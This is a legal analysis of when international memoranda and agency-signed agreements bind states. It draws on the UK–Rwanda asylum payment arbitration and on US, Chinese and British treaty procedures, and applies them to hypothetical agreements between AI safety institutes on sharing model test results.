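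Both governments later agreed that the 2022 notes were not binding and that the June 2024 notes were. Yet the two exchanges ended with almost the same formula, in which the notes would "place on record the understanding of our two Governments" and come into effect on the date of the reply. The formula therefore cannot explain the different legal result, but the paragraph on legal status, the procedure for disputes and the link to a treaty explain it much better.

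In July 2024 a newly elected British government abandoned the scheme, under which only four people had moved to Rwanda, all voluntarily. Two payments of £50 million were still scheduled, for April 2025 and April 2026. The British home secretary and Rwanda's foreign minister discussed them by telephone on 10 October. According to Rwanda's record, the foreign minister said Rwanda had entered the partnership "with a State, not a government", but assured the home secretary that Rwanda would in principle not pursue the April 2025 payment if the United Kingdom followed the right legal procedure.

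The first British draft after the call again described the note as not legally binding. Rwanda's counter-draft removed that statement and provided that the United Kingdom would make no further payments into the fund. After more drafts, the British High Commission in Kigali sent a note on 13 November. It "respectfully requests" that Rwanda forgo the payments, and a technical annex proposes that the finance notes be "accordingly amended". Rwanda's foreign ministry replied the next day that "the proposed arrangements are acceptable".

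In February 2025, the United Kingdom announced measures against Rwanda over the conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The same day, Rwanda declared the November 2024 arrangements rescinded. The United Kingdom did not make the April 2025 payment, and Rwanda began arbitration in November 2025.

Rwanda argued that it had not consented to a binding amendment in its November reply. It said that both notes in a binding exchange must contain an acceptance of the proposal, a joint understanding and a provision for a date of effect. Its June reply had contained all three, but its November reply contained only the acceptance. Rwanda also argued that "acceptable" meant capable of being accepted. It relied on the 2018 judgment between Bolivia and Chile, in which differences in wording between two notes had counted against finding an agreement.

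The tribunal applied Article 13 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers treaties that states make by exchanging documents. Such an exchange binds the states if the documents provide for that effect, or if it is "otherwise established" that the states agreed on it. Because of the omissions in Rwanda's reply, the tribunal could not find a binding agreement in the two notes alone. It then examined the drafts, the discussions and what the governments did afterwards.

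This evidence persuaded a majority that the notes were a binding amendment. Rwanda wrote in its internal record of the telephone call that the planned text, once Rwanda had approved it, "would be legally binding for both parties". Rwanda itself had proposed wording to end the payments. For three months after the exchange, officials discussed other unresolved matters by email and WhatsApp, and nobody raised the payment schedule. The majority also thought that Rwanda's attempt to rescind the arrangements tended to confirm that it had agreed to them, but Rwanda could not withdraw that consent alone.

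The tribunal rejected the claim for the 2025 payment by a majority and the claim for the 2026 payment unanimously. The asylum treaty had ended on 16 March 2026, before the second payment fell due. The tribunal also unanimously rejected claims that the United Kingdom had breached the treaty's articles on finance and on resettling refugees, according to Bir (2026), in *UK wins legal challenge over Rwanda asylum deal*. The British government claimed victory "on all grounds", as the Los Angeles Times' *International arbitrators reject $134M claim by Rwanda against U.K* (2026) reports. Rwanda accepted the result but pointed to the dissent of one of the three arbitrators, Mohamed Abdel Wahab. Rwanda's spokesperson said the dissent showed that one could also conclude that the November notes had not validly changed the financial arrangements, according to Zawya's *Rwanda accepts Hague ruling after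 losing $134mln UK asylum deal claim*.

The dissent is a reason not to treat the result as obvious, and the award binds only these two states. It also doesn't test draft conclusion 5, because the final November notes contained no clause denying legal force. But the tribunal's method matters for any government that negotiates by exchanging drafts. The tribunal called intention decisive, and the majority used an internal Rwandan document that the British had not seen when the notes were exchanged. This departs less than it appears to from *Qatar v. Bahrain*, which gave private intentions no weight, because the tribunal compared the Rwandan record with the British one to work out what the ministers had told each other. Even so, officials who negotiate an AI memorandum should expect their call notes, tracked changes and text messages to become evidence if the final wording is unclear.

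### What a non-binding text can still do

The United Kingdom paid Rwanda £270 million between 2022 and 2024 under the finance arrangement that both governments had declared non-binding. If a government breaks such a promise, the other government can protest, end the cooperation or refuse the next request, but it has no legal claim based on the promise alone. Losing that cooperation could seriously harm an AI institute that depends on a foreign counterpart for warnings about dangerous models.

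A non-binding text can also affect how lawyers read a binding one. Suppose several states have a treaty that requires "prompt" notice of dangerous AI capabilities, and all of them later sign a non-binding memorandum that describes prompt notice as notice within 48 hours. A tribunal could use the memorandum as evidence of what "prompt" means in the treaty. If it did, a state that gave notice after three weeks would be in breach of the treaty, not the memorandum. Some members of the Commission emphasised that a later agreement need not be binding to serve this purpose.

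An existing legal duty remains binding when governments repeat it in a non-binding text, because its force comes from elsewhere. Non-binding texts can contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from states' general practice and their belief that the law requires it. They can also lead to a treaty, as the 2022 memorandum with Rwanda did.

The Commission's members are more divided about estoppel, a rule that can prevent a state from going back on a position that another state has relied on to its detriment. If state B dismantled its own monitoring of AI models because state A had promised to share test results, state B might argue that state A could no longer refuse to share them. Several members urged caution because applying estoppel or the duty of good faith broadly could give legal force to promises that both sides had chosen to keep political. The special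 rapporteur plans to propose draft conclusions on these effects later.

A legislature could pass a statute requiring AI developers to meet the testing thresholds in a non-binding memorandum. If it later repealed the statute, the other state would still have no claim under international law. A clause that denies only international legal force does not rule out such domestic effects. The 2022 finance arrangement with Rwanda went further by also excluding British and Rwandan law.

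### Reading an AI memorandum

The table below is a provisional checklist, based on the cases above and on common drafting practice. No single row is decisive.

| What to look for | Points towards a legal obligation | Points away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | "This agreement is legally binding" | "Not legally binding under international law" |
| Disputes | Arbitration or a court | Consultation only |
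| Related texts | Carries out or amends a treaty | Carries out a non-binding memorandum |
| Content | A definite act by a fixed date | General aims or further talks |
| Verbs | "Shall", "agree", "undertake" | "Will", "intend", "aim to" |
| Names for the signatories | "Parties" | "Participants" |
| Start | "Enters into force" | "Comes into effect" |

The clause on legal status deserves the most weight, followed by the provisions on disputes and any link to a treaty. The verbs and names are weaker evidence. British officials, for example, usually keep "shall" for treaties and "will" for memoranda, but other governments may not know or follow that convention. The June 2024 finance notes used "arrangements", "understanding" and "come into effect", but both governments accepted that the notes were binding.

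In the invented memorandum, state A's AI institute and state B's digital ministry are to notify each other within 48 hours when a model shows a dangerous capability. The memorandum is almost certainly non-binding if it calls them participants, provides that they "will" notify each other, sends disputes to consultation and states that it has no legal force under international law. The precision of the 48-hour deadline is not enough to outweigh these terms.

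Suppose instead that the foreign ministries exchange the same text as diplomatic notes, with "shall notify", no clause denying legal force, and arbitration of disputes. That is very probably a treaty. The case is harder if the text keeps "will notify within 48 hours" and does not address legal status or disputes. A tribunal would then have to look at the drafts and at how the two sides behaved. If state B had proposed a clause denying legal force and state A had struck it out, that would be evidence of an intention to be bound, though the tribunal would still have to explain why state B later accepted the text.

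AI institutes may want a mixed text, in which cooperation is voluntary but each side must keep the other's unreleased test results confidential. Some anti-piracy agreements are already mixed in this way. The Yaoundé Code of Conduct, for instance, is expressly non-binding except for a provision on mutual assistance. Santalova reports that the Commission's special rapporteur first wrote that a binding provision automatically turns the whole agreement into a treaty, but after members raised these examples, he promised to address such exceptions in the commentary. Until the Commission settles the point, the institutes would be safer putting the confidentiality duty in a separate binding agreement, signed by someone authorized to make it.

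## If an agency signs in its own name, who is the party?

Two AI institutes could sign a text with every feature of a binding agreement, including "shall" in each clause, a date of entry into force and an arbitration clause, and it might still be unclear whom the text binds. If the title and signatures name only the institutes, and one stops doing what the text requires, the other might have a claim against that institute's state, against the institute alone, or against no one under international law.

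Governments have adopted all three answers. Their disagreement matters only for binding texts, since a non-binding memorandum gives nobody a legal claim.

### The state, the agency or neither

The argument for binding the state is that a ministry, or an AI institute inside one, is not normally a legal person that can hold rights and duties under international law. If the institutes' agreement creates such duties, only the state can owe them. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, quotes Switzerland's official treaty guide, under which the Swiss Confederation answers for obligations that its administrative units undertake, because the units have no legal personality. A 1997 French government circular, cited in the special rapporteur's second report to the International Law Commission, treats arrangements between ministers and their foreign counterparts as binding on France,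 although it calls them an unknown category in international law.

Hollis, who drafted the Inter-American Juridical Committee's guidelines, adds two practical reasons. Foreign partners will sign more readily if they know a state stands behind the promise, and all treaties will have the same legal effects, whoever signed them.

This argument is weakest on authority. Hollis supports it with the rule that the conduct of any state organ, whatever its rank, counts as conduct of the state. But that rule determines who can breach a commitment, and the question here is who can make one. Hollis acknowledges that the International Law Commission treated these as separate questions and that lawyers still need to work out how they interact. The head of an AI institute cannot commit the state by virtue of her office alone. Anyone who wants to hold the state to her signature has to show that she had full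 powers, that the two states had a practice of accepting such signatures, or that the state later confirmed hers.

Other governments hold that the agreement binds only the agency that signed it. Their best argument is based on consent, because an institute that signs in its own name, with its own small budget, has not offered its partner the resources of the whole state, and the partner can see this from the signature page. Under Chilean law, the body that signs such an agreement takes on the obligations itself, "within its budgetary possibilities".

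Mexico accepts that international law can govern these agreements but holds that they have effects only for the institutions that conclude them. Its main reason is that the federation would intrude on the constitutional powers of Mexican states and municipalities if it took responsibility for their agreements. That reasoning is much less persuasive for a federal ministry, which is part of the federal government. Mexico also argues that the federal government could not lawfully take on an agreement made without the formalities that Mexican statute requires for treaties.

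If only the agency is bound, international law has to treat it as a legal person for this one purpose, and many governments deny that it can be one. A remedy for a breach would also be hard to find, because the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, so an agency could not sue or be sued there.

Argentina holds that its ministries cannot conclude treaties because they are not subjects of international law. On this view, an agreement between two ministries is outside international law, however precise its terms. German foreign ministry guidelines and a Colombian legal handbook also describe agreements between authorities below the level of the state as creating obligations that international law does not govern. This suits much technical cooperation, such as exchanges of survey data between mapping agencies, which have little need for treaty law.

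But an obligation has to arise under some legal system. Agencies from two countries are subject to different domestic laws, and if their agreement chooses neither, it may be hard to identify what makes it binding. Peru stated that an agreement of this kind may create a legal relationship only between the institutions that sign it, but, as Hollis points out, Peru did not explain which law would govern that relationship. Two countries can also classify the same text differently. Estonia's Foreign Relations Act recognises an "inter-agency treaty" regulated by international law, so an Estonian agency might think its agreement with a Colombian agency was a treaty, while the Colombian agency was sure it was not.

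When a ministry or an institute inside one signs, the most convincing starting point is that the state is bound, but only if the text is meant to create duties under international law and the state authorised the signature. Without that authority, there may be no treaty. The agency's lack of legal personality means that it cannot be the party, but that alone does not make the state the party.

### What thirteen governments told the Inter-American committee

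The Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, took up these agreements after foreign ministry lawyers raised them in October 2016. Brazil suggested a study of memoranda of understanding, and Chile and Peru wanted it to also cover agreements by government agencies, provinces and cities. Thirteen governments answered the committee's questionnaire, and some added comments later. The table gives the positions of eight of them, and of Chile, on agreements that national ministries and agencies conclude in their own names. Chile did not answer the questionnaire but later commented on a draft of the committee's guidelines.

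| State | What its ministries and agencies can conclude | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Treaties, non-binding texts and contracts | The whole state, if the text is a treaty |
| Mexico | Agreements under international law | Only the signing body |
| Peru | Agreements under international law if they develop commitments in an existing treaty; otherwise non-binding texts or contracts | Only the signing body |
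| Uruguay | Binding or non-binding agreements | Only the signing body |
| Chile | Agreements that are not treaties | The signing body, within its budget |
| Colombia | Agreements under domestic law, and non-binding texts | Only the signing body |
| Argentina | Agreements that are not treaties | The signing body, within its own powers |
| Canada | Non-binding texts, but no treaties | No one in international law |
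| Ecuador | Usually non-binding texts | No one in international law |

Jamaica replied that the state bears international responsibility, while the agency answers to its own government for performance. However, Hollis's account of Jamaica is inconsistent. In one passage Jamaica does not regard its institutions' agreements as treaties, and in another it authorises its ministries to conclude treaties. Panama thought a new custom on responsibility for these agreements might have arisen, but gave little detail. The answers vary too much to support a customary rule.

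The committee adopted its voluntary guidelines in August 2020. Hollis designed them to expose disagreements between states, not to settle them. Under the guidelines, the legal type of an agreement between institutions of different states, such as ministries or regional governments, depends on its terms, the circumstances and what the institutions do afterwards.

An institution can make a treaty only if its own state has authorised it to conclude treaties and the other side accepts it as a treaty partner. Responsibility for the subject is not enough. A finance ministry may be the right body to share tax information, but it cannot make a treaty on the subject if its state reserves treaties to the foreign minister. The foreign partner can also refuse to deal with the ministry and insist on a treaty between the two states.

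Under the guidelines, states may presume that an agency's binding agreement makes the whole state responsible for it. Hollis advises governments to expect some partners to disagree, and to specify in the agreement whether both states accept responsibility or both limit it to the institutions. He concedes that such a clause "might be novel".

He also recommends that states with a choice give no legal effect to an agreement that an agency made without authority. Otherwise an agency might break its own country's rules to get a deal it wanted, and the state would share the consequences. Domestic courts sometimes enforce limits on who can make agreements. A deputy foreign minister of the Dominican Republic signed a memorandum with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but the country's Supreme Court treated it as void because neither the courts nor the National Congress had given it the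 review the constitution required.

Hollis acknowledges that this advice is in tension with Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which keeps most treaties valid even if the state broke its own procedures in concluding them. The tension is smaller than it looks, because Article 46 protects consent given by someone with authority to speak for the state. If an agency had no such authority under international law, its signature has no effect under Article 8 until the state confirms it, so there is no consent to protect.

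The United States expressed reservations about the guidelines. According to the special rapporteur's second report to the International Law Commission, it thought the committee had not taken enough account of member states' positions. This is a reason not to cite the guidelines as the agreed practice of the Americas, especially as only Argentina, Chile and Colombia commented on the last draft the committee circulated. The United States was not obviously objecting to the presumption that the state is bound, because in the survey it had taken the same position on its own agencies' treaties.

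### Regions and cities

For regional governments, the answer is more often in the national constitution. Swiss cantons may conclude treaties with other countries on matters within their powers. Germany's Länder (federal states) may do so where they have power to legislate, if the federal government consents. Austria's Länder may conclude treaties only with neighbouring countries and those countries' regions. Brazil's states and cities cannot conclude agreements that bind Brazil. A German Land that wanted a treaty with another country on inspecting data centres would therefore need both legislative power over the subject and the federal government's consent.

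A government can also authorise a region or territory to conclude a single agreement. In 2001 the United States wanted agreements on exchanging tax information with Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man, which are not sovereign states. It asked the United Kingdom to confirm that their governments could conclude them, and the United Kingdom did so in a document of "entrustment". The Cayman Islands had no such entrustment for a similar agreement, so the United States concluded it with the United Kingdom, which acted on the islands' behalf.

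Many regions sign agreements without any such check. Hollis identified 340 agreements, binding and non-binding, between American states and foreign powers. By the end of the twentieth century, Quebec had reportedly concluded some 230 unauthorised "ententes" with foreign governments, nearly 60% of them with foreign states. France reportedly regards its ententes with Quebec as governed by international law, while Canada holds that provinces can conclude only non-binding instruments. France may therefore believe it has rights under documents that Canada considers non-binding.

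National governments sometimes consent afterwards to agreements made without them. Seattle and British Columbia made an important agreement about the Skagit River without involving either national government. Once the two governments learned of it, they concluded a treaty in 1984 to consent to it and indemnify it. At other times a region works against its own national government, as Missouri did in 2000 when it agreed with Manitoba to cooperate in opposing water transfer projects that US federal law contemplated. Hollis thinks it unwise to treat such agreements as treaties, particularly if one of the signatories turns out to have had no power to make them.

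Most agreements between cities probably raise no such difficulty, because nobody expects to enforce them. The special rapporteur's examples include a 2017 memorandum between the City of London Corporation and the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. Another, between Palau and the Japanese prefecture of Okinawa, describes itself as non-binding. A city that hosts a large data centre could agree with a foreign city to exchange reports of incidents there, and very likely neither country would owe the other anything.

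### Draft conclusion 3, paragraph 2

The paragraph that brings agreements by parts of a state into the International Law Commission's draft covers them only where they are non-binding.

The special rapporteur first proposed to leave such agreements out. Several members of the Commission disagreed. In the Sixth Committee, 15 states supported including at least some of these agreements, seven wanted to exclude them and two urged caution. Supporters argued that the practice was significant and needed clarifying. Opponents thought it too diverse, or feared that including it would make the topic too broad to be useful to states. The special rapporteur had warned that including these agreements should not look like approval of those that foreign ministries had never authorised, but he eventually agreed to include them.

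His first text mentioned only "sub-State authorities". In his report to the International Law Commission, he explained that ministries needed no separate mention because an agreement between two ministries already counted as one between states. The drafting committee feared that readers who had not seen this explanation would overlook ministries. According to Fife, the committee replaced the phrase with "organs of the government", "territorial units" and "agencies or instrumentalities". It took "territorial units" from treaties on private international law, and the other two terms from the Commission's 1991 draft on state immunity and the United Nations convention of 2004 that followed. It rejected "organs of the State" as too broad and "central government" as awkward for federations. An AI institute inside a ministry would probably count as an organ of the government, while one that a statute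 set up as a separate body would probably count as an agency or instrumentality.

The immunity texts also contain the phrase "other entities", but the committee left it out of the paragraph to exclude private bodies. A company that tests models for a government under contract would therefore not be covered, even if it did the same work as a state institute.

The paragraph covers bodies "which may enter into such agreements", wording that reflects how domestic law may decide which bodies have the capacity to do so. But the committee did not require bodies to comply with that law. Some sign without permission, so such a condition would have excluded many of the agreements that cause confusion. Leaving it out does little harm, because a body can sign a non-binding text without having the power to create legal obligations. For the same reason, the Inter-American guidelines set no legal conditions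 of capacity for political commitments.

The paragraph does not settle who the party is when an agency signs a binding agreement. Even if two institutes' non-binding memorandum is an agreement between states, that is only a weak reason to think the same memorandum with binding terms would also be one, and therefore a treaty. The definition applies only for the purposes of the draft conclusions, and the reason for not requiring authorisation no longer holds once a text creates obligations. Draft conclusion 4 would help a reader decide whether the institutes meant the text to bind, but not whether it binds the institutes or their states. The special rapporteur thought that agreements below the level of the state might need their own draft conclusions if they turned out to work differently.

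### How to identify the party

A lawyer would start with the names in the title and the signature block. In June 2024 two measurement institutes concluded a memorandum whose title names the National Institute of Metrology of the People's Republic of China and "the Government of ...". If a text with that title were binding, the title would be good evidence that Australia was a party, but much weaker evidence that China was. A signature "for the Government of" a country suggests that the state is the party, while one "for the Institute" doesn't settle whether the party is the state or the institute.

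The agency's mandate, usually a statute or decree, shows which subjects it may deal with. An institute whose statute covers the testing of civilian models would probably lack the authority to make commitments about military ones. A power to "cooperate with foreign bodies" is weak evidence that an agency can make treaties, because it can also cooperate through non-binding texts.

Approval from senior officials is stronger evidence, but its weight depends on what they approved. Full powers from the foreign minister settle the question of authority, but a note from the foreign ministry that it has no policy objection does not. Peru's foreign ministry, for example, reviews the non-binding agreements it makes for their wording and their consistency with foreign policy, and that review would not amount to consent to a treaty.

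The other side's knowledge also matters. If an institute has told its partner in writing that it can commit only itself, the partner will find it very hard to claim later that it relied on the state. Leaving such points unstated is risky even between close allies. The United States considered certain defence memoranda with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom to be treaties, while those three governments considered them non-binding. The guidelines recommend that each side ask the other, before signing, which kinds of agreement its institution has the power to conclude.

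If these signs conflict, approval and what the two sides told each other should usually outweigh the document's title, which officials may have copied from an earlier document. The agency's mandate mainly limits what it can agree to in its own name.

### Two institutes that share test results

Suppose state A's AI institute is a unit of its technology ministry, while a statute gives state B's institute separate legal personality and its own budget. The institutes sign an agreement that each "shall" send the other the results of its tests of new frontier models within ten days. The agreement enters into force on signature and provides for arbitration. A year later, B's defence ministry asks B's institute to withhold its results on one model, and the institute does.

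If the agreement names the two governments, "represented by" their institutes, and both directors held full powers, states A and B are the parties. The separate legal personality of B's institute makes no difference, since it signed for the state. The defence ministry's request doesn't excuse B from handing over its institute's test results. But the duty covers only the institutes' own tests, so the defence ministry does not have to hand over results from its own tests, even though the whole of state B is bound.

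Now suppose that the agreement names only the institutes, that neither director held full powers, and that B's director had emailed her counterpart before the signing to say she could commit only her own institute. State A would have a very weak claim against state B. A's institute might still have a claim against B's institute, but only if some domestic law governs the agreement and lets both bodies make it. The defence ministry would have no obligations under the agreement.

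The case is harder if the agreement names only the institutes but B's foreign ministry approved it in writing as a treaty and sent the approval to A. B has shown that it accepts the institute as its representative, so a tribunal would probably treat B as a party despite the title. The result would be less certain if B had kept the approval in its files, because A could not have relied on it when the institutes signed.

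One director may also have authority to sign for the state when the other does not. If A's director had full powers and B's had none, and B never confirmed the signature, there is no treaty between the two states, because A's consent alone cannot create one. A's institute might send its results for months, believing that B was legally bound to reciprocate. Before sending anything, it could avoid this by asking B's foreign ministry for a letter stating whether B's institute was signing for the state or only for itself.

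## Who may commit the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union under their own law?

A state can rarely escape a treaty by pointing to its own constitution, but its domestic law still matters to the other parties. Before signing, it helps them judge whether the head of an AI institute has the authority she claims and whether a legislature will see the text. After signing, it determines whether the government can compel its provinces, regulators and companies to keep the commitment.

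American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, and the United Kingdom and the European Union have two of the most active public bodies for testing or supervising those models. The four legal systems differ most in which commitments the executive can sign alone.

### Three kinds of American commitment

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Most of the country's binding international agreements are executive agreements, which do not require this two-thirds vote. Under international law, both are treaties and bind the United States.

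An executive agreement needs a basis in American law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists the three sources that the State Department accepts: a treaty the Senate has already approved, a statute, and the president's own constitutional powers. The department has relied most on statutes, some of which do not mention international agreements. It cited an existing treaty and a law that appropriated the money as authority for an agreement to compensate Canada for work on flood risks in the Columbia River Basin. A future administration might similarly cite a budget line for AI testing as authority for an agreement with a foreign institute, though Congress could object that it had approved only the spending.

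The department cited only the president's own powers as the legal basis for a security agreement with Ukraine and for agreements on the status of American forces in Ecuador and Paraguay. The Supreme Court has accepted that presidents can use those powers to settle some foreign claims, but it has said little about how much further they extend. A president would have a plausible case for using them to agree limits on military AI with China, because he commands the armed forces. They would be a much weaker basis for imposing duties on private laboratories.

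A non-binding instrument needs less domestic legal authority than a binding agreement. Every legal justification that the US State Department had published for such instruments by July 2026 relied only on the president's constitutional role in foreign affairs. These instruments include a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

### What Congress gets to see

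Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were increasingly making international commitments through executive agreements, sometimes without Congress's knowledge. The Act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the texts of these agreements, but did not let Congress veto them.

Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2023 extended the Act to certain non-binding instruments for the first time, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The Senate committee behind the change wanted diplomacy to be accountable to Congress and, where appropriate, open to the public, according to its report in the Congressional Record (2022). Every month the State Department must now send Congress the agreements and qualifying instruments that the government concluded in the previous month, with a detailed description of the legal authority for each. It must also publish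 most of this material, generally within 120 days of an agreement entering into force or an instrument taking effect, with exceptions that include classified texts.

A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. Under a State Department rule (Federal Register, 2023), relevant factors include a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, effects on the laws of the 50 states, and a need to change federal law. A promise to warn foreign governments about dangerous AI capabilities would probably qualify. An instrument also qualifies if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 a senator used this route to obtain the government's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people the United States had removed.

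Neither route covers a non-binding instrument that officials conclude or carry out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This exclusion depends on the legal authority officials use, whatever the instrument's subject. The State Department reported the understanding on military AI, citing the president's foreign affairs power as the legal authority for it. But if the Pentagon signed a non-binding memorandum on the same subject under its own authority, Congress would have no right to it under the Act. The exclusion might apply to the memorandum on crisis communications between the American and Chinese militaries that the two governments agreed to sign in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

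Unwritten understandings are even harder to trace. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Donald Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the presidents had meant this agreement to be binding, American officials would have to put it in writing and report it. The Act does not clearly require the same for an oral understanding that is only political, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even a written version might fall within the military exclusion.

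The State Department has also applied the Act imperfectly. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, counts 311 agreements and qualifying instruments that the department reported for October 2023 to March 2025, and judges its performance poor. Lawfare's publisher is suing the department over late and missing texts, so it is not a neutral observer. But GAO also made seven recommendations in June 2026, some on timeliness and completeness, and on 31 August a federal court allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed. The absence of an AI memorandum from the department's website is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

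### When an American agency signs in its own name

Under the State Department's regulations implementing the Act, an agency can commit the country, because an agreement it concludes in its own name and on its own behalf can still be an international agreement (eCFR, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, 2023). State Department lawyers, not the agency, decide whether it is one, based on its substance.

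The regulations' criteria for an international agreement are an intention to be legally bound under international law, at least two parties, precise commitments and more than trivial importance. If a binding text has no clause on governing law, international law is presumed to apply. The regulations give continuing scientific or technical cooperation, including exchanging information and pooling data, as an example of an arrangement that may be important enough. A binding agreement between two AI institutes to send each other test results within ten days would fit this description well. An Argentine or Colombian official might place the same agreement outside international law.

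A US agency must consult the Secretary of State before signing an international agreement. It must submit the text, identify the constitutional, statutory or treaty authority it relies on, and explain how it will pay for any commitment beyond its approved budget. The State Department tries to finish its review within 30 days. The agency must send the department the signed text within 15 days of concluding the agreement.

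The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Its staff must therefore also follow the department's internal order *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (1992). Before negotiating, they need permission from a senior department official or the head of an operating unit, here probably the director of the standards institute. The department's General Counsel initially assesses whether the planned text is an international agreement and, if it is, seeks authorisation from the State Department. Officials may not conclude the agreement or make oral commitments about it until the General Counsel confirms the authorisation in writing.

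The order gives the General Counsel 20 days to deliver a signed agreement to the State Department, but the regulations now allow only 15. It also covers only binding agreements, not the non-binding memoranda that AI institutes are more likely to sign. Under the State Department's regulations, agencies should consult the department early about these memoranda too, partly to make sure that the wording is non-binding.

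A foreign partner does not have to check that an agency followed these procedures, because under the regulations a failure to follow them does not affect an agreement's legal validity in American or international law. But the regulations do not give agencies authority to make agreements. If the director of the American center skipped the consultation, an agreement she signed would still stand as long as she had authority from another source. Without that authority, the agreement would be open to the objection that she had no power to commit the United States.

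### A country that was bound and a state that was not

Even a properly concluded treaty may give the federal government no power over the body whose cooperation it needs. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations by failing to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their rights under it. The court ruled that they were entitled to have American courts review their convictions and sentences. Texas had sentenced one of them, José Ernesto Medellín, to death for murder. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts refused because, under Texas rules, Medellín had raised his claim under the Convention too late.

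In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. But it held that neither the judgment nor a presidential memorandum directing state courts to give effect to it overrode Texas law. A treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it or if the treaty is self-executing, meaning that its terms show that courts were meant to apply it directly and the Senate approved it on that basis. The treaties in this case met neither condition. The president could use other lawful means to comply, but only Congress could turn the obligation into domestic law.

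Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land and that judges could apply this obligation without a new statute. Congress did not act, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The following January the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for breaching its order to delay the execution, even though the president had tried to prevent it.

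An AI treaty could produce the same result. If the United States promised to admit foreign inspectors to large data centres and the treaty was not self-executing, Texas could keep applying a conflicting state law until Congress overrode it. The president would have more control over federal bodies, and could order the Commerce Department to share its test results or the Pentagon to follow agreed limits, as long as no statute forbade it.

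### China's three names

Under Article 4 of China's 1990 law on the procedure for concluding treaties, the People's Republic concludes treaties and agreements in its own name, in the name of its government, or in the name of a government department. Because the People's Republic concludes the agreement in each case, a foreign partner that had a binding agreement with a Chinese ministry could argue from Chinese law that China was a party. Mexican law would not support that argument about a Mexican ministry.

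Who must approve an agreement in China depends partly on whose name it is made in. For an agreement in the name of the state or the government, the foreign ministry normally submits the draft to the State Council, China's cabinet, or another department does so after consulting the foreign ministry. The premier or the foreign minister signs the full powers. A department can approve an agreement within its own field, and its head can usually sign without full powers, but the agreement must go to the State Council if the matter is of major importance or falls within another department's powers. A technology ministry might therefore agree on its own to compare testing methods with another country's ministry, but a promise to limit the size of training runs would almost certainly need the State Council's decision.

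Some agreements also need ratification, which is decided by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature. These include political treaties and any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese statutes. A department that has concluded a routine agreement in its own name only has to register it with the foreign ministry. The State Council issued more detailed rules in October 2022, which took effect on 1 January 2023 and require the foreign ministry to guide and supervise other departments' treaty work. A negotiator should check whether the law or these rules have been amended before relying on a particular step.

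Many of the Chinese organisations that study AI safety are universities, research institutes or associations, which are not covered by the three names in which China can conclude treaties. The National Institute of Metrology, which concluded the 2024 memorandum with Australia, is a research institute under the market regulator. A partner that wanted a binding commitment from such a body would be safer getting the signature of the department above it. The armed forces have no separate name on the list either, so a treaty on military AI would most naturally be concluded in the name of the state or its government.

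China's constitution does not settle what force treaties have in domestic law. Some statutes give treaties priority in their own field, and in other areas the authorities adapt Chinese law to the treaty. Under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, the state must take appropriate measures to carry out its treaties without harming China's sovereignty, security or public interests. An official who did not want to hand over test results could rely on that limit under Chinese law, but it would not excuse the refusal under international law unless the treaty contained a similar exception.

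China's central government has more legal control over its provinces than the US federal government has over the states, because provincial governments are subordinate to the State Council. Under Hong Kong's Basic Law, however, the central government decides whether a Chinese treaty applies there, after seeking the views of the Hong Kong government. A foreign state that wanted an AI treaty to cover data centres in Hong Kong could not assume that China's signature was enough.

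### The British Crown and Parliament's 21 days

In the United Kingdom, the power to make treaties belongs to the Crown, and ministers exercise it without needing a statute. The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the technology ministry and has no legal personality or treaty power of its own. Its director could therefore sign a treaty only for the United Kingdom, and only with full powers (formal authorisation to sign) issued by the foreign secretary.

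Parliament's role comes from the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Before ratifying a treaty, the government must normally lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons resolves against ratification, a minister can explain why the government wants to go ahead, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then object again, so in principle it can block a treaty indefinitely. The House of Lords can only force the government to give its reasons. In January 2024 the Lords voted that the government should not ratify the asylum treaty with Rwanda until the promised protections were in place, but the government ratified it in April.

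The Act applies to ratification and similar later steps, so it does not cover a treaty that binds the country on signature. Ministers can also bypass the procedure in exceptional cases if neither House has yet objected. An AI treaty could therefore be in force before Parliament sees it.

Memoranda fall outside the Act because British officials use the term for texts they intend to be non-binding. A department can sign one in its own name, and no statute requires it to publish the text or lay it before Parliament. In 2022 the House of Lords International Agreements Committee criticised the government for using a memorandum for the first Rwanda arrangement, because the policy had serious consequences for human rights. Defenders of memoranda usually argue that officials can agree and amend them quickly and keep them confidential. Those advantages are a good reason to use memoranda for exchanging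 unreleased test results, but a poor reason to keep Parliament out of a decision to admit foreign inspectors.

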